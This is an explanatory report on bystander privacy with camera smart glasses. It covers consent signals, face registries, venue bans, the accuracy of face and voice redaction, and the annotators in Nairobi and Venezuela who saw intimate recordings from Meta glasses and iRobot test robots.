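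Researchers have also designed ways to refuse without speaking to the wearer. Al Aaraj and Markopoulou's *BLINDSPOT* runs on an ordinary smartphone. Its camera software detects a hand gesture, a flickering light or a radio signal from a bystander, and checks that the signal comes from the person in the picture, so nobody can send one in someone else's name. The system shows that the technique can work, but each manufacturer would have to build it into its own devices to protect people in the street.

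Bystanders need no equipment to signal refusal with a gesture, such as a raised palm. But they have to notice the camera first, so gestures don't work if the recording light doesn't alert them. They also have to raise a hand into the frame, which is difficult for someone carrying shopping and impossible for some disabled people. Software may mistake a wave for a refusal. A gesture made after the picture has reached the company's servers is too late to stop the upload.

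A badge or printed pattern on clothing can signal refusal even if the wearer never notices the camera. It fails when the wearer turns away, someone else stands in front of them, or they are so far off that the pattern shrinks to a few pixels. People would have to wear it every day, which would announce their objection to everyone they meet. A company might also treat the lack of a badge as consent, which would leave people who have never heard of the scheme worse off than before.

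A phone could broadcast a refusal automatically, for instance over Bluetooth. Bluetooth can reach ten metres or more and passes through some walls, so the camera's software could detect that somebody nearby objects, but not who. If the camera then blocked every picture, one passenger could stop everybody in a train carriage from using their cameras. If it ignored the signal in crowds, the refusal would fail where it is most useful. Ultra-wideband, a kind of radio that can measure distance and direction, could help match the signal to a person. The phone would have to change its broadcast code often, or shops and others could use the code to track it. People without a phone, including young children, would have no protection.

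None of these signals reaches the company by itself. The glasses have to act on the refusal before they upload the picture, or attach the refusal to the file so that the company can exclude the picture from training. If they attach it, the company still receives the picture, and the bystander has to trust the company to honour the refusal. The microphone also keeps recording after a gesture unless the software stops it.

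### Face registries

A face registry would work without any signal at the time of recording. People who object to being recorded would upload a photo of their face to the company or to an independent body. Software would turn the photo into a template, a list of numbers that describes the face, and compare it with every face in new recordings. When it found a match, it would blur the face or discard the recording. The registry would protect people who never noticed the camera, and it could also cover recordings the company already has.

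The main problem with an opt-out registry of faces is that the software has to make a template of every face in every picture to find the registered people, including the faces of people who never registered. EU law severely restricts this use of face recognition. People who refuse would also have to give the company an image of their face, the data they want to withhold. If the registry leaked, it would expose the people who care most about staying unrecognised.

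Errors would be common too. Suppose that a million people register and that the software wrongly matches two different faces once in a million comparisons. The chance that an unregistered stranger matches at least one entry is then

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

so the software would blur most strangers by mistake. This does not harm their privacy, but it would ruin many recordings, and the company would want to make the matching stricter. Stricter matching misses more of the registered people, particularly in poor light or in profile. If it missed 10% of them, someone who appeared in 50 pictures a year would remain visible in five. Both error rates are invented, and better software would reduce them, but it would still have to examine every face.

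Google's store rules forbid apps that use the glasses' camera for real-time facial identification. The rule protects bystanders from strangers who want to look up their names, but it would probably also block an independent registry app that checks faces as the glasses record.

### Venue rules

A venue can refuse recording on behalf of everyone inside, including people who would not notice smart glasses. New York barred recording-capable eyewear from its more than 1,240 courthouses from 20 July 2026. Oslo has banned smart glasses in all its schools for the whole school day, partly because pupils had reportedly already brought them into playgrounds. Potsdam has banned them from its swimming pools, and in September 2026 Hamburg's parliament called for a ban in pools and on public transport. In November the Dutch data protection authority examined six models and urged venue owners to ban AI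 camera glasses through their house rules.

Staff who enforce a ban have as much trouble as anyone else telling smart glasses from ordinary ones. Berlin's public pool operator sees practical difficulties in checking every visitor. Requiring guests to take off all glasses would be easy to enforce but would leave many unable to see properly. The hacker conference DEF CON allowed no exceptions to its ban in 2026 and told attendees with prescription smart glasses to bring another pair, according to Ars Technica's *As demand for Meta AI glasses explodes* (2026). That is reasonable to ask of people who plan months ahead for a conference, but harder to ask of someone who walks into a restaurant.

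Bans also affect blind and partially sighted people, who use the glasses to find their way and identify objects. In July 2026 Meta donated 15,000 pairs to visually impaired adults in Ireland. The Hamburg authority considers that a visually impaired user's interest may sometimes outweigh a bystander's, partly because a cane or guide dog often makes the user recognisable. A venue could exempt visually impaired users, but its staff would then have to decide who qualifies.

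House rules also work only where an owner can turn people away, such as at a pool or in a private home. The 62% in Bitkom's survey could refuse a guest at the door, but nobody can turn people away from a pavement, where doorbells and passing cars are also recording.

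## How faces and voices are removed from recordings, and what is missed

When people cannot refuse to be recorded, a company can still remove their faces, number plates and voices before anyone uses the recording. This protects only the people whose faces the software detects, and it detects some faces far less reliably than others.

### The steps of a redaction system

Hughes, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *RoboCap-10k*, describe a recent system in detail. Their dataset for training robots contains 10,000 hours of video from workers in 11 countries, who wore a hat with six cameras during their normal shifts. The workers signed consent forms, but the cameras also filmed customers, colleagues and passers-by. Most redaction systems use some or all of these steps:

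1. Detection: software scores regions of each frame for how likely they are to show a face, and draws a box around every region that scores above a threshold.
2. Tracking: the software links boxes that show the same face in neighbouring frames and fills the gaps, so a face that it missed in one frame still gets a blur.
3. Enlargement: the software makes each box slightly bigger, because a tight box can leave part of a face visible. Hughes and colleagues add 15%, and kept the margin small so that the blur would not spread onto workers' hands.
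4. Blurring or replacement: a blur mixes each pixel with its neighbours until the features disappear. Some systems paint over the region or insert a computer-generated face.
5. Checking: people look through a sample of the results for missed faces.

Two measures describe how well face detection works. Recall is the share of real faces that the software finds, and precision is the share of the boxes it draws that contain a face.

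- recall = faces found ÷ all faces in the footage
- precision = faces found ÷ all boxes drawn

If the footage contains 200 faces and the software draws 190 boxes, 180 of them around faces, recall is 90% (180 of 200) and precision is about 95% (180 of 190). Missing 20 faces harms bystanders, while the 10 wrong boxes harm the developer by needlessly blurring parts of the scene.

A lower threshold usually raises recall and reduces precision. Hughes and colleagues tested their detector on 1,336 faces. One setting found 87.7% of them with a precision of 77.4%, and a stricter setting found 77.3% with a precision of 92.4%. They used the stricter setting for the published dataset, because a mistaken blur in first-person video often covers the hands or the object that a robot should learn from. The stricter setting missed about 140 more of the test faces. These figures are for the detector alone,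 and tracking recovers some of the missed faces.

### From manual checks to automatic tools

*Ego4D* (2021), an early example of large-scale redaction, relied heavily on manual work. Where footage showed people who had not agreed to appear, software blurred faces and number plates, and reviewers then removed wrong blurs and marked what the software had missed. The process took about 780 hours of manual work for every 500 hours of video. At that rate, redacting 10,000 hours of video would take eight people a year of full-time work.

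Meta built EgoBlur for Project Aria, its research programme with camera glasses, and published it in 2023. The system uses one detector for faces and another for number plates, then blurs what they find (Raina, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2023, *EgoBlur*). To train the face detector, the researchers used an existing detector, RetinaFace, to mark the faces in a large collection of images. They had no such model for number plates, so people labelled more than 200,000 images by hand.

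The team then tested the face detector on 23,242 faces in Aria footage. The glasses have one colour camera and two greyscale cameras, and recall varied with the camera and the conditions:

| Faces in the Aria footage | Recall, colour | Recall, greyscale |
|---|---|---|
| All faces | 93.8% | 89.9% |
| Turned away from the camera | 92.8% | 88.0% |
| Partly hidden | 89.2% | 87.6% |
| In very dark conditions | 85.4% | 75.8% |
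| Cut off | 43.0% | 50.2% |

A face cut off by the edge of the picture often belongs to someone near the wearer, such as a passenger in the next seat. The visible part may still be large and sharp enough for an acquaintance to recognise.

Developers have since extended or replaced EgoBlur. *EgoEMS* (2025), a dataset of emergency medical work, added a second stage because EgoBlur may miss partly hidden faces and faces in profile. In that stage, one model searches each frame for anything that matches the word "face", and another tracks each match forwards and backwards through the video.

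Meta has also released a second generation of EgoBlur. Meta's *EgoBlur* page says the new version has a separate detection threshold for each of the five cameras on Meta's newer research glasses. The page names Meta's test datasets but gives no recall figures. Meta trained the new face detector further on 250,000 images. Of these, 160,000 came from the newer glasses but contained only 24,000 faces, so most of them had no faces and could only train the detector on what not to blur.

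### Which faces the software misses

How well a tool hides faces and number plates depends as much on the footage as on the software. *Training-Free Anonymization of Driving Data with Promptable Segmentation* (Buettner, Azer and Flohr, 2026) compares several tools on street recordings made from a car and from a small vehicle on a bicycle lane. It counts a face or number plate as protected if the tool covers at least 80% of it. The paper's own system, FM-ANONYMIZE, uses general-purpose models that find whatever a text prompt names. It also estimates each person's posture in three dimensions, so it can tell a visible face from the back of a head.

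| Tool | Faces protected | Plates protected | Wrong face blurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EgoBlur, default threshold | 42.7% | 40.7% | 3 |
| EgoBlur, lower threshold | 59.9% | 63.8% | 148 |
| UrbanAnonymizer | 93.7% | 73.0% | 486 |
| deface | 96.6% | does not cover plates | 414 |
| FM-ANONYMIZE | 97.1% | 93.4% | 149 |

EgoBlur found 93.8% of faces in Meta's colour footage but protected only 42.7% in a second team's test. Three differences may help explain the gap: EgoBlur was built for footage from glasses, its default threshold is strict, and the two teams measured success differently. When a company quotes a recall figure from one kind of recording, that figure is therefore weak evidence of how well its tool works on another.

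Buettner and colleagues set their own system's thresholds on these recordings, which gives it an advantage there. But it also did best on PP4AV, a public collection of driving images that they used only for testing, where it protected 97.8% of faces. By default it leaves faces smaller than 8 by 8 pixels unblurred, because strangers are very hard to recognise at that size. They warn that acquaintances or recognition software might still identify people from faces that small.

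Other systems also miss many small faces. Hughes and colleagues' detector found 51.1% of faces between 24 and 32 pixels, against 77.3% of all faces. It found 71.2% of faces near the edge of the picture, where wide-angle lenses distort them most. RetinaFace, which many developers use, found only 1.4% of the small faces at a comparable setting. It was trained on ordinary photographs, which rarely show people from above through a wide-angle lens.

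Evidence on skin tone and age is more reassuring, but it comes from easier footage. Raina and colleagues also tested EgoBlur on videos of participants in seven countries, where recall was between 99.7% and 99.9% for every skin tone and at least 99.2% for every age group. With so few misses, the test could hardly reveal differences between groups, and it does not show whether differences appear in the dark or at the edge of the picture.

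The same test did find a difference for MediaPipe, a fast detector from Google, which missed about 1% of faces with medium skin tones but 3.4% of those with the darkest of ten tones. *The Visual Experience Dataset* (2024) reports that most detectors did worse on non-white faces and on children, and its developers chose RetinaFace because it was more consistent. Raina and colleagues' test covered only adult age groups, so it provides no evidence about EgoBlur's recall for children.

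### How often a face stays visible

A high recall per frame can still leave most people visible at some point in a video. Suppose that the software finds 95% of faces in each frame, that a bystander is in view for one second, or 30 frames, and that a miss in one frame has no effect on the next. The chance that the software finds the face in every frame is 0.95^30, or about 21%. The chance that the face appears unblurred in at least one frame is

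1 − 0.95^30 ≈ 79%

Real misses are not independent. Neighbouring frames look almost the same, so software that misses a dark or cut-off face once will probably miss it again. Suppose instead that 90% of faces are easy to find, with a recall of 99.9%, and 10% are hard, with a recall of 51%, close to the figures for small and cut-off faces. The average recall is still 95%. An easy face now has about a 3% chance of appearing unblurred in at least one of the 30 frames, and a hard face is practically certain to. Across all faces, the share is

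0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 100% ≈ 13%

Far fewer people appear unblurred than under the first assumption, but the software leaves the hard faces visible in about half of their frames. The split between easy and hard faces is hypothetical, and the true split depends on the footage. The software may also have trouble finding the same person repeatedly. For example, a partner who usually sits beside the wearer will often be at the edge of the picture.

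Tracking fixes isolated misses well, because the software can use a detection in a nearby frame to hide the face in the frame it missed. It doesn't help if the software never detects the person's face, or if there is only a single still image, which is what smart glasses often send to an assistant. At 95% recall, 5% of the faces in those images stay visible.

Clustering also makes it harder to check a sample. If reviewers look at 300 randomly chosen faces and find no misses, they can be about 95% confident that the software misses fewer than 1% (3 ÷ 300). But if the 300 faces come from a few recordings in good light, the result doesn't show how well the software works in a dim bar. A company could truthfully report very different figures depending on which recordings it checked. The software used for *The Visual Experience Dataset* found over 99% of faces in a sample of 150 typical frames,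 but just over 87% in an audit of the most difficult recordings.

### Voices

The safest way to protect voices is not to record them, and Hughes and colleagues captured no sound. Companies that make voice assistants or meeting recorders need audio, so they have to choose among less complete methods.

One way to remove voices is to publish text instead of sound. *SuperMemory-VQA* (2026), a dataset for testing AI systems on questions about long recordings, withholds the original audio. Software transcribed the speech, and people then removed private information that participants had accidentally revealed. A transcript omits the speaker's voice, which can identify them, and their tone.

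Words can reveal a lot about a speaker even after the voice is removed. If a woman near the wearer says, "I'm Dr Okafor's daughter, and I start at St Mary's on Monday," removing the two names still leaves a doctor's daughter with a new job, and the video may show where she was standing. Software can search for names, phone numbers and addresses, but it will struggle with details that identify someone only in combination. Human editors can catch more, but they have to read or hear the private remarks to remove them. Meta's UK policy on transcripts therefore protects bystanders' voices better than what they say.

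Voice conversion software separates the words and intonation of a recording from the characteristics of the speaker's voice, then generates the same speech in an artificial voice. Developers can still train on the timing and melody of speech, which a transcript loses. How well this protects the speaker depends on the attacker. In the VoicePrivacy Challenge, a research competition that began in 2020, the organisers also test converted speech against attackers who know the conversion method and train their recognition software on its output. These attackers link more recordings to the right speaker than ordinary recognition software does. Voice conversion also leaves the spoken words unchanged.

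Software can instead delete all speech except the wearer's. It can compare each voice with a sample from the wearer, or use several microphones to work out where a sound comes from. Pogorelec reports that Google's glasses use directional microphones that focus on the wearer by default. But the wearer may repeat what someone else said, and live translation needs the other person's voice, which the software would delete.

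### What redaction costs the model

Blurring a face removes information that a model could learn from, and how much this matters depends on the task. Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, blurred the faces in a standard photograph collection and trained models to recognise objects. Accuracy fell by at most about one percentage point, which is plausible because most of the categories are not about people. Hukkelås and Lindseth (2023), in *Does Image Anonymization Impact Computer Vision Training?*, trained models to detect people and estimate their posture. Blurring and similar methods reduced performance substantially, especially when they covered whole bodies, while replacing faces with realistic generated ones caused only a small loss.

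The developer of a dishwashing robot can blur faces without losing much useful information. Someone training a car to predict whether a pedestrian will step into the road would lose more, because the direction of the pedestrian's gaze is a useful clue.

Generated faces are meant to keep such clues. *SydneyScapes* (2025), a collection of Australian street scenes, replaced real faces with artificial ones and blurred number plates. Buettner and colleagues went further and guided the generator with each person's estimated head position. They ran an existing posture detector on the altered images and measured how closely its results matched those from the originals, on a scale from 0 to 100:

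| Images from their own recordings | Whole body | Head only |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred heads | 54.1 | 22.1 |
| Generated heads | 79.6 | 69.7 |

The test measures how much visual information remains in the altered images, but the researchers did not train a model on them, so the effect on a trained model could be larger or smaller than the test suggests.

Researchers also tested whether face recognition software with access to the original pictures could still recognise the faces. It matched 4.0% of the blurred faces and 6.2% of the generated ones to the right original. With a much lighter blur, it matched about half, and with an older method of generating faces, it matched 64.9%. The older method's detector had missed 38 of the 225 faces, and the software identified all 38, but it also identified more than half of the faces that the method had replaced. A face that looks artificial to a person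 may therefore still contain enough of the original for software to recognise it.

Generated faces also make it harder to find real faces that were missed, which the recognition test does not measure. A reviewer can spot an unblurred face in a blurred video at a glance. If the faces are replaced with realistic artificial ones, the reviewer would have to compare each face with the original to tell which are real.

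### Google's promise to redact faces

Izadi (2026) announced in *Designing for privacy on intelligent eyewear* that Google plans to redact bystanders' faces before Gemini processes an image from smart glasses. The glasses go on sale on 10 December. According to KSL's *Google knows smart glasses have a privacy problem*, which reprints a CNN report, the redaction applies only when the wearer asks the assistant a question. Photos and videos that the wearer saves keep every face, so uploading one to an AI service also uploads the bystanders' faces.

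Public descriptions of the method are brief, and neither KSL nor Pogorelec gives a recall figure or says whether the software blurs faces or paints over them. Where the software runs also matters. If it ran on Google's servers, unredacted images would still leave the wearer's phone, whereas redaction on the glasses or phone would keep bystanders' faces from reaching Google.

Redacting on a small device is harder. Meta's second-generation EgoBlur takes about 21 milliseconds to process a two-megapixel picture on a graphics processor, but 1.5 seconds on an ordinary processor. Phones have specialised chips that narrow this gap, but a manufacturer may still prefer a smaller, faster detector, which is likely to miss more faces. In Raina and colleagues' 2023 test on colour footage from glasses, MediaPipe, which Google designed for speed, found only 53.3% of the faces, while EgoBlur found 93.8%.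 Google may well use something better now.

If Google keeps its promise not to train on these pictures, any face the redaction misses would reach Gemini but not a training set. Anyone with the glasses could roughly test the redaction by asking Gemini to describe the expressions of people nearby. A correct description would suggest that the redaction had missed their faces.

### Before or after people look

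Blurring protects bystanders from human reviewers only if it happens before the reviewers see the footage. A company that blurs faces just before it trains a model or publishes a dataset may keep them out of the training data and public view, but annotators will already have seen them. Buettner and colleagues therefore recommend redacting recordings before labelling. In Project Aria, Meta's software blurs faces and number plates as recordings enter its system, before researchers can use them.

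In earlier public tests of prototype glasses, Google removed faces and number plates from the images it kept for analysis, then let only a small number of employees see them, and deleted them after 30 days, according to its *Limited AR Prototype Testing in Public*. Meta says it filters pictures from its glasses before reviewers see them, but annotators have reported that the blurring sometimes failed.

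An annotator cannot mark where a pedestrian is looking if the head has already been blurred, which gives a company a reason to postpone the blurring. Replacing real faces with generated ones reduces this problem, because the annotator can still see which way the head is facing.

Some people will probably still have to see unredacted faces. Annotators marked the faces in about 1,000 hours of video so that Hughes and colleagues could train their detector. For *SuperMemory-VQA*, reviewers checked the automatic blurring by hand, which meant looking at the faces it had missed. A company can give this work to a small team under strict rules, but it cannot check the blurring without letting someone see those faces. If it buys redaction as a cloud service, it also has to send the raw recordings to an outside provider. Buettner and colleagues avoid this by running their software on their own computers.

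The company also has to decide what to do with the original recordings. Hughes and colleagues say they do not distribute the unblurred video, so users of the dataset cannot reverse the blur. But a company that keeps the originals can go back to them later, and anyone who breaks into its storage would see every face.

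## What annotators do with the recordings and what they see

Annotators still have to look at or listen to what redaction leaves in a recording. How much of it they need depends on the task. In the earlier café example, someone asks their glasses about a menu while a waiter and other guests are in view.

### Boxes, descriptions and transcripts

To teach a model to find objects, annotators draw a box around each object in a picture and choose its name from a list. The café picture might get one box for the menu, one for a cup and one for the waiter. Help Net Security's *Workers reviewing Meta Ray-Ban footage encounter users’ intimate moments* lists this among the tasks of people who label recordings from Meta's glasses.

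The boxes have to be accurate. A common check is to compare two people's boxes for the same object:

- agreement = area that both boxes cover ÷ area that at least one box covers

Suppose both boxes around the waiter are 100 pixels wide and 200 high, but one sits 20 pixels further to the right. They share 16,000 pixels and together cover 24,000, so the agreement is only 67%. Annotators therefore zoom in to place the edges, so they look at a stranger's body much more closely than someone scrolling through photos would.

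For more precise labels, annotators trace an object's outline instead. According to The Decoder, software suggests the outline and people correct it. This saves time, but it probably means people spend more of their day on pictures the software handles badly, such as those of dark rooms and partly hidden bodies.

To teach a model to connect pictures with language, annotators describe what happens in a scene. For the café, they might write, "A waiter points to a line on the menu while two guests talk at the next table." An accurate description can record private facts. If one of the guests is injecting insulin, the annotator should mention it, and that fact stays in the description even if software has blurred the guest's face.

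Annotators transcribe speech by listening to a recording and correcting the text that software produced. For example, an annotator might change "How much is the soap?" to "How much is the soup?" The software may have made this error because a guest was talking at the same time. The annotator then has to listen to the guest as well, perhaps several times, to work out which words are the wearer's.

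### Checking the assistant's answers

Annotators also judge whether the assistant's answers are correct. If the wearer asks "How much is the soup?" and the assistant answers "€8.50", the annotator needs the original picture and question to check the answer.

An annotator checking the answer "€8.50" needs the picture to see whether that is the price of the soup or of the item on the line below. The annotator also needs the question, because €8.50 might be the right answer to "How much is the salad?" If the answer is wrong, the developer wants to know why. The assistant may have misheard the question, received a blurred picture or misread a legible price, and each mistake needs a different correction.

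The annotator does not need to see the waiter's face to check the price of soup. But another wearer may ask "Is the woman by the door waving at me?", and software that crops or blurs the picture beforehand has to predict which part the question is about. If the assistant misinterpreted the question, the software may make the same mistake and crop or blur out the part the annotator needs.

Accidental recordings cause a further problem, because an annotator often has to look at the picture and listen to the sound to tell that a question was not meant for the assistant. So an annotator sees the people in these pictures because the pictures were taken by accident.

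### The investigation in Nairobi

The Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten published an investigation on 27 February 2026 into the work of annotators in Nairobi for Sama, an outsourcing company headquartered in San Francisco, according to TechCabal's *Kenyan workers training Meta’s AI glasses say they see users’ most intimate*. Sama is a pioneer of "impact sourcing", which means employing disadvantaged people at outsourcing centres to reduce poverty.

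Daring Fireball's *Low-Wage Contractors in Kenya See What Users See* (2026), which quotes the English text, names the reporters as Naipanoi Lepapa, Ahmed Abdigadir and Julia Lindblom. They interviewed more than 30 Sama employees at various levels. Several had annotated video, images or speech for Meta, but some had worked only on other projects, so fewer than 30 may have handled recordings from the glasses. The reporters did not see the recordings or enter the annotators' workrooms, so what is known about the recordings comes from the workers' descriptions.

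The workers described seeing people use the toilet, undress and have sex, as well as bank cards and other financial details. One told the reporters, "We see everything, from living rooms to naked bodies." Another assumed that the people did not know they were recording, because otherwise they would not have done it. The Decoder notes that several workers gave such accounts, which makes it unlikely that one person invented them, although colleagues in the same office may repeat each other's stories.

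### Which of the people were bystanders

Many of the people in the recordings were probably not users, although headlines about the case referred to users' intimate moments. The camera faces away from the wearer, so it shows the wearer's body mainly in mirrors, when the wearer looks down, or after the wearer has taken the glasses off. Someone filmed walking naked out of a bathroom is therefore likely to be a partner, relative or guest.

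One worker described a man who put his glasses on a bedside table and left the room, after which his wife came in and changed her clothes. She probably did not know that the glasses were recording. The glasses must have sent a video clip, because a single picture could not show this sequence. A recording of sex from the wearer's viewpoint also mostly shows the other person, while a visible bank card more often belongs to the wearer.

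According to Fortune (2026), annotators get such recordings from wearers who opt in to sharing data for AI training. This overstates how much choice American wearers had, because Meta had not yet given them an opt-out. A wearer who did opt in would still have consented only for themselves, not for a wife who came into the bedroom.

### The claim that blurring failed

Meta's software is supposed to blur faces before annotators see the recordings. Workers in Nairobi said some faces remained visible, and a former Meta employee told the reporters that the software sometimes missed faces in difficult light.

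This is plausible, because EgoBlur, the tool Meta built for its research glasses, also missed more faces in the dark. Meta may use different software for its consumer glasses, so EgoBlur's results do not show how many faces the annotators saw. But such misses are most likely in places like bedrooms in the evening.

Even perfect face blurring would have done little to protect the woman in the bedroom, because the annotator would still have watched her undress. To prevent that, Meta would need a second filter that discards recordings of naked people before anyone reviews them. Such a filter would also miss some cases, but its mistakes would do the company little harm, since a recording of someone undressing rarely helps an assistant answer questions.

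### What Meta said

According to Business Standard (2026), Meta's terms tell users that it will review their exchanges with its AI "in some cases", and that this review may be automatic or manual (done by a person). Bystanders have no reason to read these terms. A wearer who reads them carefully could learn that strangers may see the pictures, though perhaps not that these strangers work for another company in another country.

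Meta gave a fuller reply in September 2026, while defending itself in court. Hong (2026), in *‘Feeding the beast’*, quotes a spokesperson who said that to improve its products, Meta may review data from people who use its assistant, as many other companies do. The spokesperson added that the company takes steps to filter the data to "help remove identifying information" and protect people's privacy.

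Meta's statement and the workers' accounts could both be true. Meta did not deny that people review recordings, and it said only that its filter helps to remove identifying information. A filter that works most of the time would be consistent with both. The spokesperson gave no error rate and did not say whether Meta also removes nudity.

### How common such recordings are

The workers' accounts do not show what share of the recordings is intimate. Annotators handle so many items that even very rare ones turn up regularly. Suppose that an annotator handles 300 items a day on 230 days a year, or 69,000 items in total. All the figures in this example are invented:

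| Share of items that are intimate | Per annotator per year | Per team of 30 per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | about 7 | about 200 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 69 | about 2,100 |
| 1 in 100 | 690 | 20,700 |

An annotator sees an intimate recording every seven or eight weeks in the first row and three a day in the last row. Workers in either situation could truthfully say that they see people undressing. People also remember a shocking clip far better than the thousands of menus and plant pots in between, so even an honest worker might overestimate the share of intimate recordings.

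The recordings that annotators see are also not typical of all recordings. If Meta prefers to review recordings in which the assistant failed, accidental recordings will be overrepresented, and so will intimate scenes. A worker's impression of how common such recordings are would then be too high for everything wearers send to Meta, but could still be correct for what people review.

Even if only a small share of the pictures were intimate, the problem would not be small. If a company kept 200,000 pictures a day, as in the earlier rough estimate, and people reviewed all of them, a share of one in 10,000 would mean 20 intimate pictures a day, or 7,300 a year. No number of interviews can establish the actual share, but Meta could measure it by counting the intimate pictures in a random sample of the items it sends to annotators. A regulator could ask it to do so.

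The workers' accounts also do not show how often the blurring failed, which countries the people lived in, or which function of the glasses produced each clip. They still establish that strangers saw some people in intimate situations, which Meta has not disputed in its public replies.

### Working conditions

Annotators have less freedom than other viewers to look away from a disturbing video, because they have to study it until they finish the box, outline or description. Ephantus Kanyugi, vice-president of the Data Labelers Association, a Nairobi group with 800 members, told AFP about labelling crime scene photographs for an AI system that was to write autopsy reports. Labellers had to zoom in on dead people's wounds to outline them, and he said that nobody offered them mental health support. 404 Media also spoke to Kenyan labellers who are organising for better pay and conditions, and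 one described the toll of labelling explicit material.

Neither account concerns Meta's glasses. Intimate recordings also cause a different kind of distress from the sight of wounds, because the annotator knows that the people are real and did not expect an audience. This harms both the woman in the bedroom, who loses her privacy, and the worker, who has to take part in the intrusion to earn a living.

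Sama says it pays living wages and provides medical cover and on-site counselling, according to TechTrendsKE's *Over 1,000 Jobs at Risk as Sama Announces Nairobi Office Redundancies* (2026). Counselling may help workers afterwards, but it does not reduce what they have to watch. *The poverty of ethical AI* (Muldoon, Cant and colleagues, 2023), based on fieldwork at three of Sama's centres in East Africa, is critical of the company's claim to offer an ethical supply chain. It was published before Meta's glasses could answer questions about pictures, so it does not cover the glasses project.

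A simple way to reduce it would be to let annotators skip any recording without giving a reason. But one worker told the Swedish reporters that employees were expected to do the work without questioning it, and that anyone who asked questions would lose their job. This is one person's account, but it resembles an allegation from a different group of Sama workers, the content moderators, who decided whether posts on Meta's platforms broke the rules. According to Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, thirty former moderators are suing Meta and Sama's Kenyan subsidiary for 3.6 billion shillings. One of them accuses the companies of dismissing people who did not do as they were told.

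The moderators' cases are about violence and abuse in posts, not recordings from glasses, and Sama gave up moderation in 2023. The cases are relevant to annotators because they show how long a dispute over psychological harm can last. In mid-November, Ngugi (2026) reported in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* that the moderators were still trying to establish who is responsible for the damage they describe.

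Annotators also work under strict secrecy. They are not allowed to bring personal devices into the office, and one worker mentioned cameras throughout the building. These rules help protect the people recorded, since a worker with a phone could copy a stranger's bedroom video. But they also prevent workers from documenting what they see, which is one reason the investigation had to rely on interviews.

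Confidentiality agreements make it risky for annotators even to give interviews. The reporters wrote that one man who met them in a Nairobi hotel could have lost everything if his employer had found out. Annotators know the most about failed blurring, but these risks discourage them from speaking about it, and the bystanders in the recordings are unlikely to hear about it from anyone else. A company that wanted to learn about these failures could give annotators a button to report a visible face or a naked person, and send the reports directly to the client as well as to the annotators' managers.

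### The end of Meta's contract with Sama

Less than two months after the investigation appeared, Meta ended its contract with Sama. On 16 April 2026 Sama announced redundancies that could affect up to 1,108 employees in Nairobi. TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* reports that most of them worked on the Meta contract, whereas Tech-ish quotes Sama's wording, "a significant number". Tech-ish also points out that neither company said whether that contract included the work on the glasses. The 1,108 jobs therefore don't show how many people reviewed recordings from the glasses.

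Meta said it cancelled its contract with Sama because Sama did not meet its standards, a claim Sama rejected, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw what its glasses*. Sama also said it had tried to negotiate and keep the contract. HapaKenya (2026) reported that others suspected Meta wanted to get away from the scandal.

The timing fits all of these explanations. Meta may have found shortcomings at Sama once it looked more closely, or it may have objected mainly because workers had talked. In either case, ending the contract does not solve the problem the workers described, because Meta decides which recordings go to annotators and how to filter them, and another vendor's staff could see the same kinds of scenes. As of September, Meta still said that it may review data from people who use the assistant.

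The loss of the contract also affected people who had nothing to do with the interviews. Annotators elsewhere who are thinking of talking to a journalist now know that more than a thousand workers in Nairobi may lose their jobs after such a report, whether or not the report was the cause. 404 Media's reporter found that nearly everyone they met in Kenya had worked as a data labeller or content moderator, or knew someone who had, so the news probably spread quickly.

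Kenya's data protection commissioner confirmed on 31 March 2026 that it was investigating the glasses on its own initiative. More than 150 organisations supported the inquiry, according to HapaKenya. The commissioner can question Sama about access to the recordings, but Meta made the decisions about selection and blurring. Whether Meta could lawfully send recordings from other countries to Kenya is a separate question. British regulators also opened an inquiry, and a US lawsuit over the glasses now includes bystanders.

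Sama told creditors in a letter that it was winding down and liquidating its assets, and it blamed lawsuits, Perrigo (2026) reported on 9 November in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*. This may make the Kenyan inquiry harder, because the commissioner will have to trace former employees and secure records while the company sells its assets.

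## Why sending recordings to an outside vendor adds risk

Anyone who can see a recording on a screen can copy it, whether they work for the device maker or a vendor. Hiring a vendor usually means more people see the recording, more computers store it, and the device maker knows less about who the viewers are. Sama kept phones out of its workrooms, but many annotators work at home on their own computers, where nobody can enforce such a rule.

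### From a test robot to a Facebook group

In the best-documented leak, the recordings came from test versions of iRobot's Roomba J series, a robot vacuum with a front-facing camera. In 2020 these robots took pictures inside homes in North America, Europe and Asia and sent them to iRobot, which passed them to Scale AI, a San Francisco company that hires workers around the world to label data. According to MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023), gig workers in Venezuela labeled the objects in the pictures and could see people's faces in some of them.

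That autumn, workers posted at least 15 of the images to private groups on Facebook, Discord and elsewhere. One set showed a young woman sitting on a toilet. Another image showed a boy of about eight or nine lying on a hallway floor with his face clearly visible, according to the magazine's first report, extracted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Screenshots from Roomba video recording of a woman on the toilet*.

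Eileen Guo, who investigated the case, explained in Marketplace's *How private images captured by a robot vacuum ended up online* (2023) that the workers did not mean to violate anyone's privacy. They wanted help identifying strange shapes in homes very different from those in Venezuela. Annotation companies often forbid workers to discuss a project even with colleagues, as the journalist Josh Dzieza told Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2023). If the Venezuelan workers had similar instructions, the secrecy may have contributed to the leak, because workers who can't ask colleagues for help may ask an online group instead. A help function in the labelling software would remove that reason to post.

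The screenshot of the woman on the toilet came with a note telling labellers not to tag it because it was only there for context. The note may have been automatic, since the image was one of a series of video stills, but workers still received the image when they had nothing to label in it.

iRobot has said that it shared more than two million images with Scale AI and an unknown number with other annotation platforms, according to beSpacific's *A Roomba recorded a woman on the toilet*. Fifteen leaked images would be about one in 133,000 of those two million. That is a minimum, because journalists saw only the screenshots that someone gave them, and the magazine's interviews with annotators suggest that other images also got out.

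### What the testers had signed

Nearly a dozen people who had taken part in iRobot's data collection between 2019 and 2022 contacted the magazine after its first report. Six of them independently shared similar versions of a "global test agreement". The agreement let iRobot use testers' text, video, images and audio for purposes including machine learning and object detection. In return, iRobot promised to vet outside vendors for privacy and security and to bind them to strict confidentiality.

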